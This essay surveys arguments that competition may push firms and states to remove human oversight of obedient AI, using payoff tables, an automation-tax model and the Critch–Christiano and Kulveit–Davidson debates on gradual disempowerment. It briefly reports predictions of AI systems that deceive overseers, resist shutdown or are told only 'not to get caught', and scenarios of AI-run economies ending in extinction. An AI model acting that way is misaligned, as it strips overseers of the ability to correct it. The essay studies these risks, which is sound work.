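# Competitive delegation to obedient AI and the case for binding international rules on human oversight

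## Obedient AI, human oversight and collective action: the basic ideas

Competitive delegation happens when organisations, such as firms or armed forces, hand decisions to AI systems because they expect to otherwise fall behind rivals that do. The problem comes more from incentives than from engineering, since it can arise even when every AI system does exactly what its owner wants. Some writers argue that only a binding international agreement could keep people in charge of important decisions under that pressure. Others think that weaker measures would be enough, or that firms and states have good reason to keep people involved anyway.

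Suppose two firms sell building materials in the same region. Each uses an AI system that quotes prices, orders stock and grants credit exactly as instructed, and each employs a manager who must approve any deal above $100,000. The manager catches a bad deal now and then, but approval takes half a day, and a builder who wants a price this morning will buy from whichever firm answers first. The owners of both firms would be content to keep this arrangement, but they know that either firm could take a good part of the other's business by letting its system close large deals without approval.

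### What obedience settles

An AI system is obedient, or aligned with the party it serves, when it does what that party wants and has no conflicting aims of its own. That party, which may be a person, a firm or a state, is called its principal. Economists use the same word in the principal-agent problem, where someone gives a task to an agent whose interests differ from theirs. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) applies this idea to people who use chatbots, and attributes an AI's departures from its user's wishes more to its training and settings than to any intention. Assuming that an AI is obedient means assuming that the principal-agent problem no longer arises between it and its principal.

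Many problems remain even when an AI system is obedient. Obedience concerns aims, not skill, so an obedient system can still misread an instruction or lack a fact it needs. An obedient credit system will also serve a loan shark as well as it serves a credit union, because obedience does not make the principal's wishes good for anyone else.

Obedience also does not resolve conflicts or coordination problems between principals. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that aligning AI agents with different actors cannot prevent conflict if the actors' own interests diverge. Agents can fail to coordinate even when those interests coincide. In one experiment, they trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they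 pull over to the left. Although each model followed its own country's rules, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training.

### Delegation and oversight

Delegation means letting an AI system make a decision that a person used to make or approve. Human oversight is a person's ability to understand, approve, correct or stop what the system does. For example, when a firm uses an AI system to make deals, having a human in the loop means that a manager must approve each deal before it closes. With a human on the loop, the system closes deals by itself while the manager watches and can intervene. With no human role, the system closes deals unsupervised, and any manager learns about them afterwards from the accounts.

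In practice these arrangements can be hard to tell apart. A manager whose system presents 600 deals in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each, and so is formally in the loop but may understand very little about the deals. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) leaves open how many AI agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or error, and accepts that closer oversight of sensitive tasks may cost more.

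That cost affects competition between firms. Hammond and colleagues expect AI systems that act autonomously and adapt while in use to have a competitive advantage over systems with humans in the loop. If they are right, a firm's choice about its own manager also affects its rivals.

### Why removing the human can be the better choice

The table below uses game theory to lay this out simply. Each firm either keeps or removes its manager, and the numbers show how good each outcome is for the owners, with Firm A's number first.

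| | Firm B keeps the manager | Firm B removes the manager |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps the manager** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Firm A removes the manager** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Firm B keeps its manager, Firm A gets 3 by keeping its own and 4 by removing it, because it then wins the urgent orders. If Firm B removes its manager, Firm A gets 0 by keeping its own, since it loses those orders and still pays a salary, and 1 by removing it. Firm A therefore gains 1 by removing its manager whatever Firm B does. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. Firm B faces the same payoffs, so both firms remove their managers and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping them. They end up worse off because neither takes trade from the other once both are fast, and both have lost the manager's checks.

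This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had all held back. Hila ranks the payoffs the same way in a closely related choice between checking an AI's output when the task requires it and delegating for maximum throughput. If enough firms and ministries chose as these two do, people might slowly lose their influence over the economy and the state without any sudden takeover. Some writers call this gradual disempowerment.

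The numbers in the table are assumed, but *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) derives numbers of this kind from an economic model of firms that replace workers with AI. In a simplified version, replacing a worker saves a firm 6 but reduces the whole sector's sales by 10, because the laid-off worker has less to spend. Two firms share the market equally, so each loses 5. If only one firm replaces a worker, it ends up 1 ahead and its rival 5 behind. If both do, each saves 6 and loses 10, ending up 4 behind. The rival's loss of 5 is an externality, a cost of one party's choice that falls on others. A monopolist would keep the worker because it would bear the full loss of 10 itself.

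The harm in this model comes through consumer spending, not missed errors, so the model is not evidence about human oversight itself. It does show how a dilemma can arise even among firms that fully foresee the outcome. Talking may not help, because each firm's most profitable choice stays the same even if every firm agrees that restraint would raise all their profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that no non-binding agreement can fix the problem. However, the firms in their model choose only once, while rivals who meet repeatedly can punish each other later.

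A one-off prisoner's dilemma calls for enforcement. In the example of the two managers, if an authority fines any firm 2 for removing its manager, a firm that removes alone gets 2 instead of 4, and if both remove, each gets minus 1 instead of 1. Keeping the manager is then better whatever the rival does, and any certain fine above 1 would have the same effect. The chance of detection matters as much as the size of the fine. If inspectors catch only half of the removals, a fine of 2 costs a firm 1 on average, which exactly cancels the gain from removal and leaves the owners indifferent.

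### Two games with different numbers

Small changes to the payoffs produce quite different problems. The next table gives what one firm receives in each situation.

| Game | Both keep | Removes alone | Keeps alone | Both remove | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Enforcement |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Assurance |
| Keeping is always best | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Nothing |

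In the stag hunt, a firm that removes its manager while the other keeps its own gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because some customers distrust a firm where nobody checks large deals. If Firm B keeps its manager, Firm A now does better to keep its own (3 against 2). If Firm B removes its manager, Firm A does better to follow (1 against 0). Each firm wants to match the other, and both prefer the outcome where they keep their managers. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

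Here the obstacle is each firm's doubt about the other. With these numbers, Firm A should keep its manager if it thinks Firm B is more likely than not to do the same. If being the only firm to remove its manager brought 2.8, Firm A would need to be more than five-sixths sure. A stag hunt can therefore end as badly as a prisoner's dilemma, but it can be solved without fines, because a firm that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat. The firms need only assurance about each other, for instance from an open declaration or mutual inspection. Hila finds a game of this type in small teams that decide whether to disclose their use of AI. Everyone does best by following the same norm as the others, and everyone prefers the stricter norm.

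In the remaining row of the table, a firm that is alone in keeping its manager gets 2 instead of 0, because the errors the manager catches are worth more than most of the lost orders. By keeping its manager, Firm A gets 3 instead of 2 if Firm B also keeps its manager, and 2 instead of 1 if Firm B does not. The firms don't need a rule to protect them from each other, because a firm that dismisses its manager hurts itself, and its owners will presumably find this out.

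In the opposite case, which game theorists call Deadlock, each firm does best to remove the human, and both are better off when both do. The race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has this form in every round, with two safe players getting 1 each and two unsafe players getting 2 each. But unsafe play also adds to a player's own risk of losing everything. Over a whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping the loss. Once the risk passes about 13 per cent, both would do better to be safe, and Deadlock becomes a social dilemma. The payoffs also leave out effects on anyone else. Two firms might both profit from removing their managers while harming their customers or neighbours.

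### The dispute over which game it is

Much of the disagreement about competitive delegation is about these numbers, which a description in words seldom settles. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-5.1 to sort 1,612 entries from a catalogue of AI risks. The model classed 604 of them as involving strategic interaction and matched each of these to about three of six standard games on average. That average is probably on the high side, because the model was instructed to be generous with its matches. Still, one of the paper's own scenarios illustrates the difficulty. A defence minister must choose between verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and rapid deployment, while a rival state makes the same choice. The scenario is a prisoner's dilemma only because it stipulates that deploying alone is better for the minister's country than mutual limits.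 If mutual limits were the best outcome instead and everything else stayed the same, it would be a stag hunt.

Writers on the race between states to build very advanced AI have debated this at length. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the prisoner's dilemma behind the case for racing to artificial general intelligence, then rejects it, arguing that racing is not in a state's own interest. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is better described as a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues model two states that may be in any of four situations. In one both pause, in another both race, and in a third either outcome is stable and which one occurs depends on trust. In the fourth the leading state pauses while the one behind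 races to catch up, which shows that rivals need not face the same payoffs. Which situation the states are in depends mainly on how bad they think losing control of the AI would be.

These arguments do not apply directly to obedient AI. If AI does what its principal wants, the harm from losing control drops to zero, which removes the main reason for pausing in the model that Roussel and colleagues use. Two of the dangers in *The Manhattan Trap* would remain. A nuclear-armed state might attack its rival's data centres before the project is finished, to avoid ending up at the rival's mercy. And the few people in command of an obedient superintelligence could seize power at home. The claim that states with obedient AI face a stag hunt has to rest on dangers like these.

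### Races to the bottom and binding commitments

A legislature can impose the fine in the example above within its own country. De Neufville (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, describes three kinds of remedy for collective action problems: regulation, private markets and self-organisation by communities. He thinks none of them suits every case. Regulation is limited when the rivals are in different countries. Suppose one country requires a person to approve every deal above $100,000 and its neighbour does not. Firms in the stricter country lose orders and threaten to move, so its government raises the threshold to $1 million. The neighbour's government then, to keep its lead, drops its requirement for yearly audits. This is a regulatory race to the bottom, in which governments weaken rules in turn to attract or keep business or military advantage. Hammond and colleagues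 count it as a failure of cooperation between parties with partly opposed interests. Not every repeal is part of such a race, since a government may just think a rule is bad.

No legislature has authority over states, so they can restrain one another only by agreement. A binding commitment is an obligation under international law, usually in a treaty that a state has formally consented to. A non-binding commitment, such as a declaration, a guideline or a voluntary pledge, carries political weight but no legal duty. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states negotiate on autonomous weapons, binds its members, but the eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons that they adopted in 2019 are non-binding. Even a binding treaty obliges only the states that join it, many treaties allow members to withdraw, and often no court can compel a member to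 comply. In a stag hunt, a declaration may be enough if the other side believes it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a binding rule helps only to the extent that it makes a breach harmful to the state that commits it or likely to be detected.

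## The argument that competition removes humans even when AI obeys

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) set out an early and detailed version of the argument that competition can push people out of decisions. He was interested in processes that keep going no matter which people or machines carry out the steps.

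Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up, which makes the process robust. Different people lead at different moments, which makes it "agent-agnostic". It may even be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to persuade one member to skip the restaurant.

Critch worries about competitive pressure to produce. In a story called the Production Web, companies buy software that advises their managers and soon let it manage staff directly. Companies that are slow to automate fall behind. The most automated ones strike deals fastest, until they form a network that can run without any human input. In one of Critch's variations, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up with the flow of payments, regulators demand more detailed reports, and some countries loosen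 their rules to attract the new companies. Stricter countries then loosen theirs too or become less important. All the versions end with human extinction, after the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch calls the competitive pressure a control loop because it eliminates slower ways of producing things wherever they survive, much as a thermostat corrects a cold room. If that is right, fixing or shutting down a single AI system or company does little good, because others will carry out the same steps. Critch still wants well-designed AI systems but thinks someone must also reduce the pressure.

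Keeping a person in the loop may not be enough either. Critch describes two countries whose systems monitor each other's arsenals for signs of attack. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and in the other, teams of people have public orders to retaliate if the systems report an attack. A malfunction starts a catastrophic war in both versions, and the people make no difference because their orders leave them nothing to decide.

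These stories only partly assume obedient AI. In the Production Web, the companies' true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters", and people eventually discover that those objectives conflict with human survival. Without that conflict, it is less clear why the companies would use up the oxygen.

### The automated chief executive

In a reply to critics, Critch gave an example that fits obedient AI more closely. A company has an AI chief executive that does what its board asks. At first, the directors meet with it regularly to review its plans and correct it where it has misjudged what they want. These meetings make its decisions suit them better.

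But the meetings are slow, and the company is losing business to faster rivals, so the directors tell the executive to make more decisions alone. It may warn them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead anyway.

The rivals then do the same. Suppose every board in the industry starts with weekly meetings. One switches to monthly meetings and gains an advantage, which disappears within a year as the others follow. A board can then regain the advantage only by switching to quarterly meetings. At each step, the directors would prefer that every company had kept weekly meetings, but a board that returned to them alone would lose business. The executive follows the board's instructions throughout, including the instruction to stop asking the board.

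The executive could point out where this is leading, but Critch answers that the board has by then told it to move too fast for many such conversations. The boards could also agree with each other to keep their meetings, and Critch sees such an agreement as the way out. But rivals often fail to reach such agreements, and competition law restricts what they may agree on.

This executive follows every instruction, but whether it still counts as obedient is disputed. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objects that an AI that drifts from what its board really wants is misaligned in the ordinary sense. The example also depends on how much business the company loses by holding the meetings. If a monthly meeting delays only a few decisions a year, a rival gains almost nothing by cancelling its own, and the process stops. Critch expects small advantages that add up over time, but gives no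 figures.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, made a related argument from evolution. Natural selection can act on AI systems as well as on animals, because it requires only that individuals differ, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. Firms create these conditions when they use many different systems, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever works best. Hendrycks expects people to check an AI's output carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, "oversight will be removed in the name of efficiency". He expects firms and countries that keep oversight to lose to those that remove it. Removing oversight after a long run without errors does not require competition, since a monopolist whose reviewer had found none for two years might also stop paying for reviews.

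Hendrycks goes on to predict selfish AI systems that deceive their overseers and resist shutdown, which obedient AI would not do. But part of the prediction still applies if all AI is obedient, because competition can favour the owners with the fewest scruples. Hendrycks imagines some companies telling their AI not to break the law and others telling it only not to get caught. An AI with the looser instruction has more options and will tend to do better, so competitors have a reason to give their own AI the same instruction.

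### Institutions that needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from firms to whole societies. It argues that economies and governments have treated people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. A state that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend the vote, whatever its rulers think of the population. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP and pay for labour about 60 per cent, so the economy consists largely of people working for other people.

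They make six claims:

1. People influence large systems such as economies and governments, and these systems broadly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees it.
2. Two things keep the systems in line: deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' need for human work and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both of these weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
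4. Where the systems already reward harmful outcomes, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on each other, so trouble in one can make the others worse. Wealth, for example, can buy influence over laws that create more wealth.
6. If the systems drift far enough together, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence events, and may even struggle to survive.

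The most important claim is that institutions serve people because they need people. It is hard to test because nobody has seen a society whose institutions don't. None of the claims requires an AI to disobey. Kulveit and colleagues write that the drift can occur while each AI system follows its goals, and conclude that aligning individual systems is not enough.

The argument includes four reasons for firms to hand work and decisions to AI. The first is competitive pressure. AI may choose investments and suppliers better and faster than people do, so a company that keeps strict human oversight could become uncompetitive. Second, AI is easy to scale, since a firm can copy a trained system for the price of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Third, regulation adds to AI's advantage, because employers must pay social security contributions and follow minimum-wage and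 safety laws for human workers, with few equivalent requirements for AI. Finally, people and firms may stop investing in human skills that they expect AI to replace, which leaves fewer skilled people and makes replacement more likely.

A monopolist would face no pressure from rivals, but it would still want cheap copies of AI and lighter regulation, so a rule that ended the competition would not necessarily keep people in their jobs.

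For a long time, the outcome might not look like a disaster. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder case in which people grow richer through investments or government payments, while AI decides more and more of what the economy produces. In the worst case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

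### States without taxpayers or soldiers

Governments face pressures too, because a country that relies on people for defence, economic planning and regulation may fall behind one that gives more power to AI. AI could also do officials' work more cheaply, without taking bribes or building up a personal following. Kulveit and colleagues write, "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not."

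Most governments depend largely on taxes from their citizens, which gives them a reason to keep people productive and cooperative. If AI produced most of a country's output, the government could rely on taxes from AI profits instead. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar revenue and depend less on their citizens. The comparison supports their argument but does not settle it, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

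Soldiers and police officers also limit what a government can do. They can refuse orders, and a government that abuses the people they come from risks a coup. With AI, a government could instead rely on automated weapons and on surveillance that lets it stop protests before they grow. Obedience makes this problem worse, because obedient machines would fire on a crowd when ordered to, even where human soldiers might refuse.

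Kulveit and colleagues think that when people lose influence over the economy, the state or culture, using one of the others to restore it can simply move the problem. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government responds by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. People then depend on the government for money, while the government no longer depends on taxes from their work. If the government then regulates AI-made news and entertainment to protect citizens, it gains power over what they hear about the government. Giving voters more direct power would leave the state more exposed to whatever AI-made media have led them to believe. Companies that profit from AI can also spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

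People may also lose the ability to object. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a loop in which institutions treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and delegate more to AI. People then lose the skills to challenge the AI, and keep their votes and formal authority but little actual power.

Some evidence supports the step about lost skills. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) cites a study of four Polish endoscopy centres that introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before the change to 22.4 per cent in the three months after it. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, and the study covers one narrow skill, but a drop of that size within months is a bad sign for anyone who relies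 on people to catch an AI's mistakes.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest rules that require human oversight of critical decisions, among other measures, but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them. If only some countries adopt such rules, the strongest economies may end up in the countries whose people have the least influence, so they think success depends on international coordination. They also quote Critch's 2024 estimate of an additional 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. That estimate is a personal judgement, and no probability follows from the six claims.

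### A model of the race between firms

How far could competition push firms beyond what they would choose together? Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas answer this with mathematics, though for a different kind of harm. In the full version of their model, there are N identical firms with L jobs each. Firm i gives a share αᵢ of its jobs to AI and saves s on each one, which is the wage minus the cost of the AI. Each further job is harder to automate than the last, and a larger k means that this difficulty grows faster. Laid-off workers recover only part of their lost wages and so spend less, and each automated job reduces the whole sector's sales by ℓ. The firm's profit is

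profit = Π₀ + L × (s αᵢ − ℓ ᾱ − ½ k αᵢ²)

where Π₀ is the firm's profit if nobody automates, and ᾱ is the average share of jobs that the firms automate.

Automating one more job saves a firm s and costs it ℓ/N, its share of the lost sales. The firm keeps automating until the rising difficulty of each further job cancels the gain, at a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its jobs. If the firms maximised their joint profit instead, they would count the whole loss of ℓ and stop at (s − ℓ)/k. Competition therefore raises the automated share by ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k. A firm's best choice does not depend on what its rivals do, so automating the larger share is a dominant strategy, like removing the manager in the two suppliers' payoff table.

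In the authors' example, AI costs 30 per cent of the wage, and workers recover 30 per cent of their lost wages and spend half of their income in the sector. If the wage is 1, then s is 0.7 and ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35. The table below uses these values and k = 1. Profit and income are per original job.

| Number of firms | Share each firm automates | Share that maximises joint profit | Gap | Extra profit from automating | Workers' income |
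|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% | 0 | 0.061 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 35% | 17.5 points | 0.046 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 66.5% | 35% | 31.5 points | 0.012 | 0.53 |
| Very many | 70% | 35% | 35 points | 0 | 0.51 |

With very many firms, competition wipes out the entire benefit of automation to their owners. Each firm saves 0.49 per job, but it spends half of that on integrating the AI and loses the other half in sales, so it earns exactly what it would have earned if nobody had automated. Workers lose almost half of their income. Better AI widens the gap further. If AI also produces more per job than a person does, each firm automates more to take customers from the others, but because they all do it, none of them gains customers.

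Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test whether six policies would close this gap. With ten firms, each firm still automates 66.5 per cent of its jobs under a universal basic income, because the income raises its sales by the same amount however much it automates. A tax on profits also changes nothing, since the level of automation that maximises profit before the tax also maximises it afterwards. Retraining would halve the gap if workers recovered 65 per cent of their lost wages instead of 30 per cent. Giving workers a share of profits helps less. Even if firms handed over all their profits, they would still automate 63.6 per cent of jobs. If five of the ten firms agreed to act together, those five would still automate 52.5 per cent of their jobs, and each would gain by breaking the agreement.

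A tax on each automated job is the only one of the six policies that closes the gap. The right rate is ℓ(1 − 1/N), the part of the lost sales that falls on other firms. With ten firms, the tax is 0.315 of the wage, or almost a third, and it cuts automation to 35 per cent. The paper notes that a tax in a single country could push automation abroad.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that firms would restrain each other even if they interacted repeatedly. They argue, without modeling it, that punishment would come too late because firms cannot easily see how much their rivals have automated and automation is expensive to reverse. A tax authority would see automation more easily because it can demand payroll and purchasing records.

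An economist might also object that prices would adjust. *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* argues, against an earlier scenario of layoffs and falling demand, that lower prices would naturally slow the decline because people buy more when things get cheaper. In the model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, prices do fall far enough that firms sell everything they make. The firms still lose revenue, so the gap remains, but workers' smaller incomes buy more than the table suggests.

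Whether firms face a prisoner's dilemma depends on the details. In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) study firms that can use AI either alongside a full team or to replace part of it. Suppose a firm's full team costs 100, and replacing part of it with AI would save 70. The full team gives better service, which earns the firm extra money equal to half the size of the local market. Outsiders spend 100 in that market, and local workers spend half their pay there. If the other firms keep their teams, the market is worth 150 and the extra earnings are 75, so the firm keeps its team too. If the others have cut theirs, the market shrinks to 115 and the extra earnings to 57.5, so the firm does better to save the 70.

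This is a stag hunt, and Banerjee and Wang find that both outcomes can last even when wages are free to fall. Which one occurs can depend on what firms expect each other to do. They treat the dilemma of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas as the case where workers' spending is too weak to make keeping the team worthwhile. The remedy for a stag hunt is different, since a permanent corrective tax or subsidy may not be enough to move a local economy that is stuck with automated firms. Temporary support could move it if the support lasted until enough firms had rebuilt their teams.

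### Which harms create a collective action problem

In these models, firms share a loss of consumer demand, not a loss of human control. A firm could automate 70 per cent of its jobs and still have a manager approve every large deal, or it could let an AI approve those deals by itself and automate no other jobs.

The reasoning carries over if part of the harm from removing a human falls on others. Let h be the total harm from removing one human decision-maker, and b the fraction of that harm the firm bears. In a model of the same form, the firm would remove people up to a share (s − bh)/k, while the best share for everyone affected would be (s − h)/k. The gap is h(1 − b)/k, which is half as large if the firm bears half the harm as if it bears none, and disappears if the firm bears all of it. In that last case the firm may still make a mistake, but it has every reason to correct it, and there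 is no collective action problem for a rule to solve.

A lender that uses its own money and lets an AI approve loans without review comes close to this, as does a firm that stops training successors to its experienced staff. In Catrinescu's model, firms that use AI for junior work save money at once but eventually run short of experienced staff. Lost output is zero until 2032, then reaches 1.5 per cent by 2035 and 9 per cent by 2050. Most of that loss falls on the firm itself. A manager who looks only three years ahead might ignore it, but then the conflict is between the manager and the owners, who can change how they pay and judge managers without their rivals' agreement.

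The same paper gives the programming forum Stack Overflow as an example of a shared loss. The forum received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014, and supplied much of the coding knowledge that went into the first AI models. The number of questions was already falling before those models arrived, then fell faster, to about 1,400 a month by July 2026. Each programmer who asked an AI instead saved time, while almost all of the harm from losing a public source of new answers fell on others.

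The two building suppliers meet the condition less obviously. When one of them removes its manager, it suffers from the bad deals that follow, but it also wins orders that would have gone to its rival. Similarly, each board in Critch's example loses some control over its own company and takes business from the others. The harm that Kulveit and colleagues describe is the loss of human influence over society as a whole. A single firm causes and bears only a tiny part of that harm, so b is close to zero and the condition holds almost completely. The uncertain quantity is h, which nobody has measured.

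It also matters who is harmed. If the harm falls on rival firms, they would all benefit from a rule that bound them equally, and might support one. If it falls on patients, borrowers or citizens, the firms may profit together from removing people and lobby against any rule. Similarly, a government that hands its courts to AI mainly harms its own citizens and can reverse that decision on its own, but one that hands over its air defences also harms its neighbours, who have less time to find out whether an attack is real.

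## The argument that obedient AI leaves people in charge

People can stop making decisions without losing control of the results. Someone who hires a fund manager no longer picks shares, but still owns them, receives the dividends and can dismiss the manager. Critics of the argument from competition think that firms and governments could likewise hand almost every decision to obedient AI, and the people they act for would still get what they want.

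### What happens to the profits

Paul Christiano made this case in the comments on Critch's essay. He agreed that competition would push firms to automate completely, including those with aligned AI. But he argued that competition determines only how firms produce things, not who receives the profits, which an aligned firm would pay to its shareholders. If one of the two building suppliers automated everything and made $5 million a year, its AI could compete as hard as possible until December and then ask the owners how to spend the money.

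Christiano asked which decision an aligned chief executive would get wrong. In the Production Web story, people run out of food, water and oxygen while the factories still get electricity. An aligned executive would work at least as hard to secure oxygen for its shareholders as to secure electricity for its factories. It would also have told the board much earlier where things were heading. Because the companies in the story do neither, Christiano thinks it is a story about misaligned AI.

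Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that the automated chief executive becomes slightly less aligned each time its board cancels a meeting. Critch also warned against treating numbers close to 1 as if they were 1. If each decision preserved 99.99 per cent of what the board wants and the losses multiplied, 10,000 decisions would preserve about 37 per cent of it, and a million would preserve almost nothing. But the losses need not multiply. A slightly wrong price in March does not usually make the price in April worse, and an AI that wants to serve its board would try to correct its own mistakes. Critch doubts that such self-correction is reliable.

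Christiano considers such an executive plainly misaligned and compared it to an AI that returns people's property only if they check on it every day. One reader suggested that the disagreement depends on how hard the checks are. On this view, an AI that a small team can correct in a couple of days was already close to what the board wanted, while one that takes a large part of its original training effort to correct was never very obedient.

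Some of Critch's worry remains even if the AI has perfect aims. An AI executive can guess wrong about what the board wants if the board has stopped telling it, and the board may also have given it a poor instruction. Another reader pointed out that a company can raise its share price while poisoning the town where its shareholders live, and an obedient AI told to raise the share price might do that.

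### What it costs to stay in charge

Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how much growth people would have to give up to keep AI working for human ends. Christiano thought it would be very little. He estimated that if investors on average reinvested 99 per cent of their returns, a person who reinvested 95 per cent and spent the rest would lose about half their share of the economy by the time it had grown 10,000-fold. If everyone earns the same rate of return, the loss is smaller, about 31 per cent.

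The same arithmetic applies to oversight. The table shows how much of their original share of the economy people would keep if oversight made their wealth grow more slowly than everyone else's. A 10 per cent reduction in the growth rate, for example, means growth of 9 per cent a year instead of 10.

| Reduction in growth rate | Share kept after 100-fold growth | Share kept after 10,000-fold growth |
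|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% |
| 4% | 83% | 69% |
| 10% | 63% | 40% |
| 50% | 10% | 1% |

Nobody knows which row is realistic. Critch accepted that supporting people would be only a small disadvantage in the long run, but expected a larger one early on. In Critch's example, two rival countries both want to preserve human values, but a group within one of them cares more about efficiency. The group's AI serves it faithfully and makes the country more productive, so the other country lets a similar group grow. Each step is too small to alarm either government.

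Christiano asked why people who want power for its own sake would outgrow equally careful investors who want a good future. Critch answered that others would copy the power-seekers or invest in them, and that American and Chinese power-seekers would cooperate easily because they want the same simple thing. Christiano found this unconvincing, because an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would lose business to them. Critch gave the example of two monopolies that agree to charge each other less because both benefit. But companies whose owners want a good future could make the same deal, so the example does not show why power-seekers would pull ahead.

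However, Christiano's argument applies to control over profits, which is easy to keep because the owners can decide how to spend them after the competition ends. Having a person approve each deal, by contrast, takes time during the competition. The building suppliers' owners could therefore stay rich and fully in control of their money while both managers lost their jobs.

### Owners, taxes and truthful advisers

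Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, applied similar reasoning to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues. If AI does all the work, people will earn no wages, but some will still own the companies, land and machines. If AI systems earn no wages either, all income goes to those owners. If AI systems do earn wages, competition could push their pay down to the cost of the computing power they run on, because companies can quickly add more systems, and they would have nothing left to save. If they earned more than that, governments could tax more than half of it and give the money to people.

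Such payments would leave people dependent on the government every year. Davidson suggests instead that the state give everyone some capital, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the interest.

Davidson also expects people with money to keep their influence over culture, even if AI produces most of it, because they choose what to buy. Those who fell for harmful material would visibly do badly, and others would copy people who were doing well. Davidson does not consider this argument conclusive.

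Davidson finds it hard to see how presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose power if their AI were aligned. Truthful advisers could warn them that their actions were leading to disaster, and Davidson thinks a group this small could easily coordinate to stop it.

Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, and keeping them in charge might be like letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. An official who wants to prevent floods may do so better with an AI that adjusts hundreds of sluice gates every minute than by approving each adjustment. Davidson writes that refusing to hand over control "could be a grave mistake" if aligned AI decides better than people do.

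Davidson accepts that everyone could lose power even if researchers solve alignment, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The guess comes from an essay that Davidson describes as very rough and based on a couple of days' work. The risk could still be large if the other two dangers are likely. A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied that a risk can be worth considering even if others are more likely.

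### How owners could still lose control

Kulveit answered that the danger exists even with aligned AI, at least if "aligned" means that the AI does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants reasonably well. Ownership is less secure than it looks, because property rights depend on a state that enforces them. Losing property would also matter more without wages, because people could not earn more to replace it and might go hungry, as a pensioner might after losing his pension.

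Owning a broad mix of shares might not protect people either. Another author pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Davidson replied that such restrictions favour the people who are allowed to invest, but don't move wealth from people to AI.

Kulveit also distinguished formal power from real power. Medieval English kings had a large say in customs duties and could spend the money. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but he has little say in how the government spends it. AI's owners could similarly lose any say over the money it earns in their names. One reader objected that the kings did not lose power peacefully. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and James II was deposed. Later kings gave way partly because they knew this history, so the comparison fits a violent takeover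 better than a gradual one.

Calling an institution's AI obedient also doesn't specify whom it obeys. If a government's AI serves the state in general, Kulveit expects officials to end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves the president personally, a republic could become a dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials in the first case would not notice the problem and change the AI's goals. They might be unable to if no single official could legally change the goals and they could not agree on a change. Every AI system could then obey the institution perfectly while nobody in the institution could change its course.

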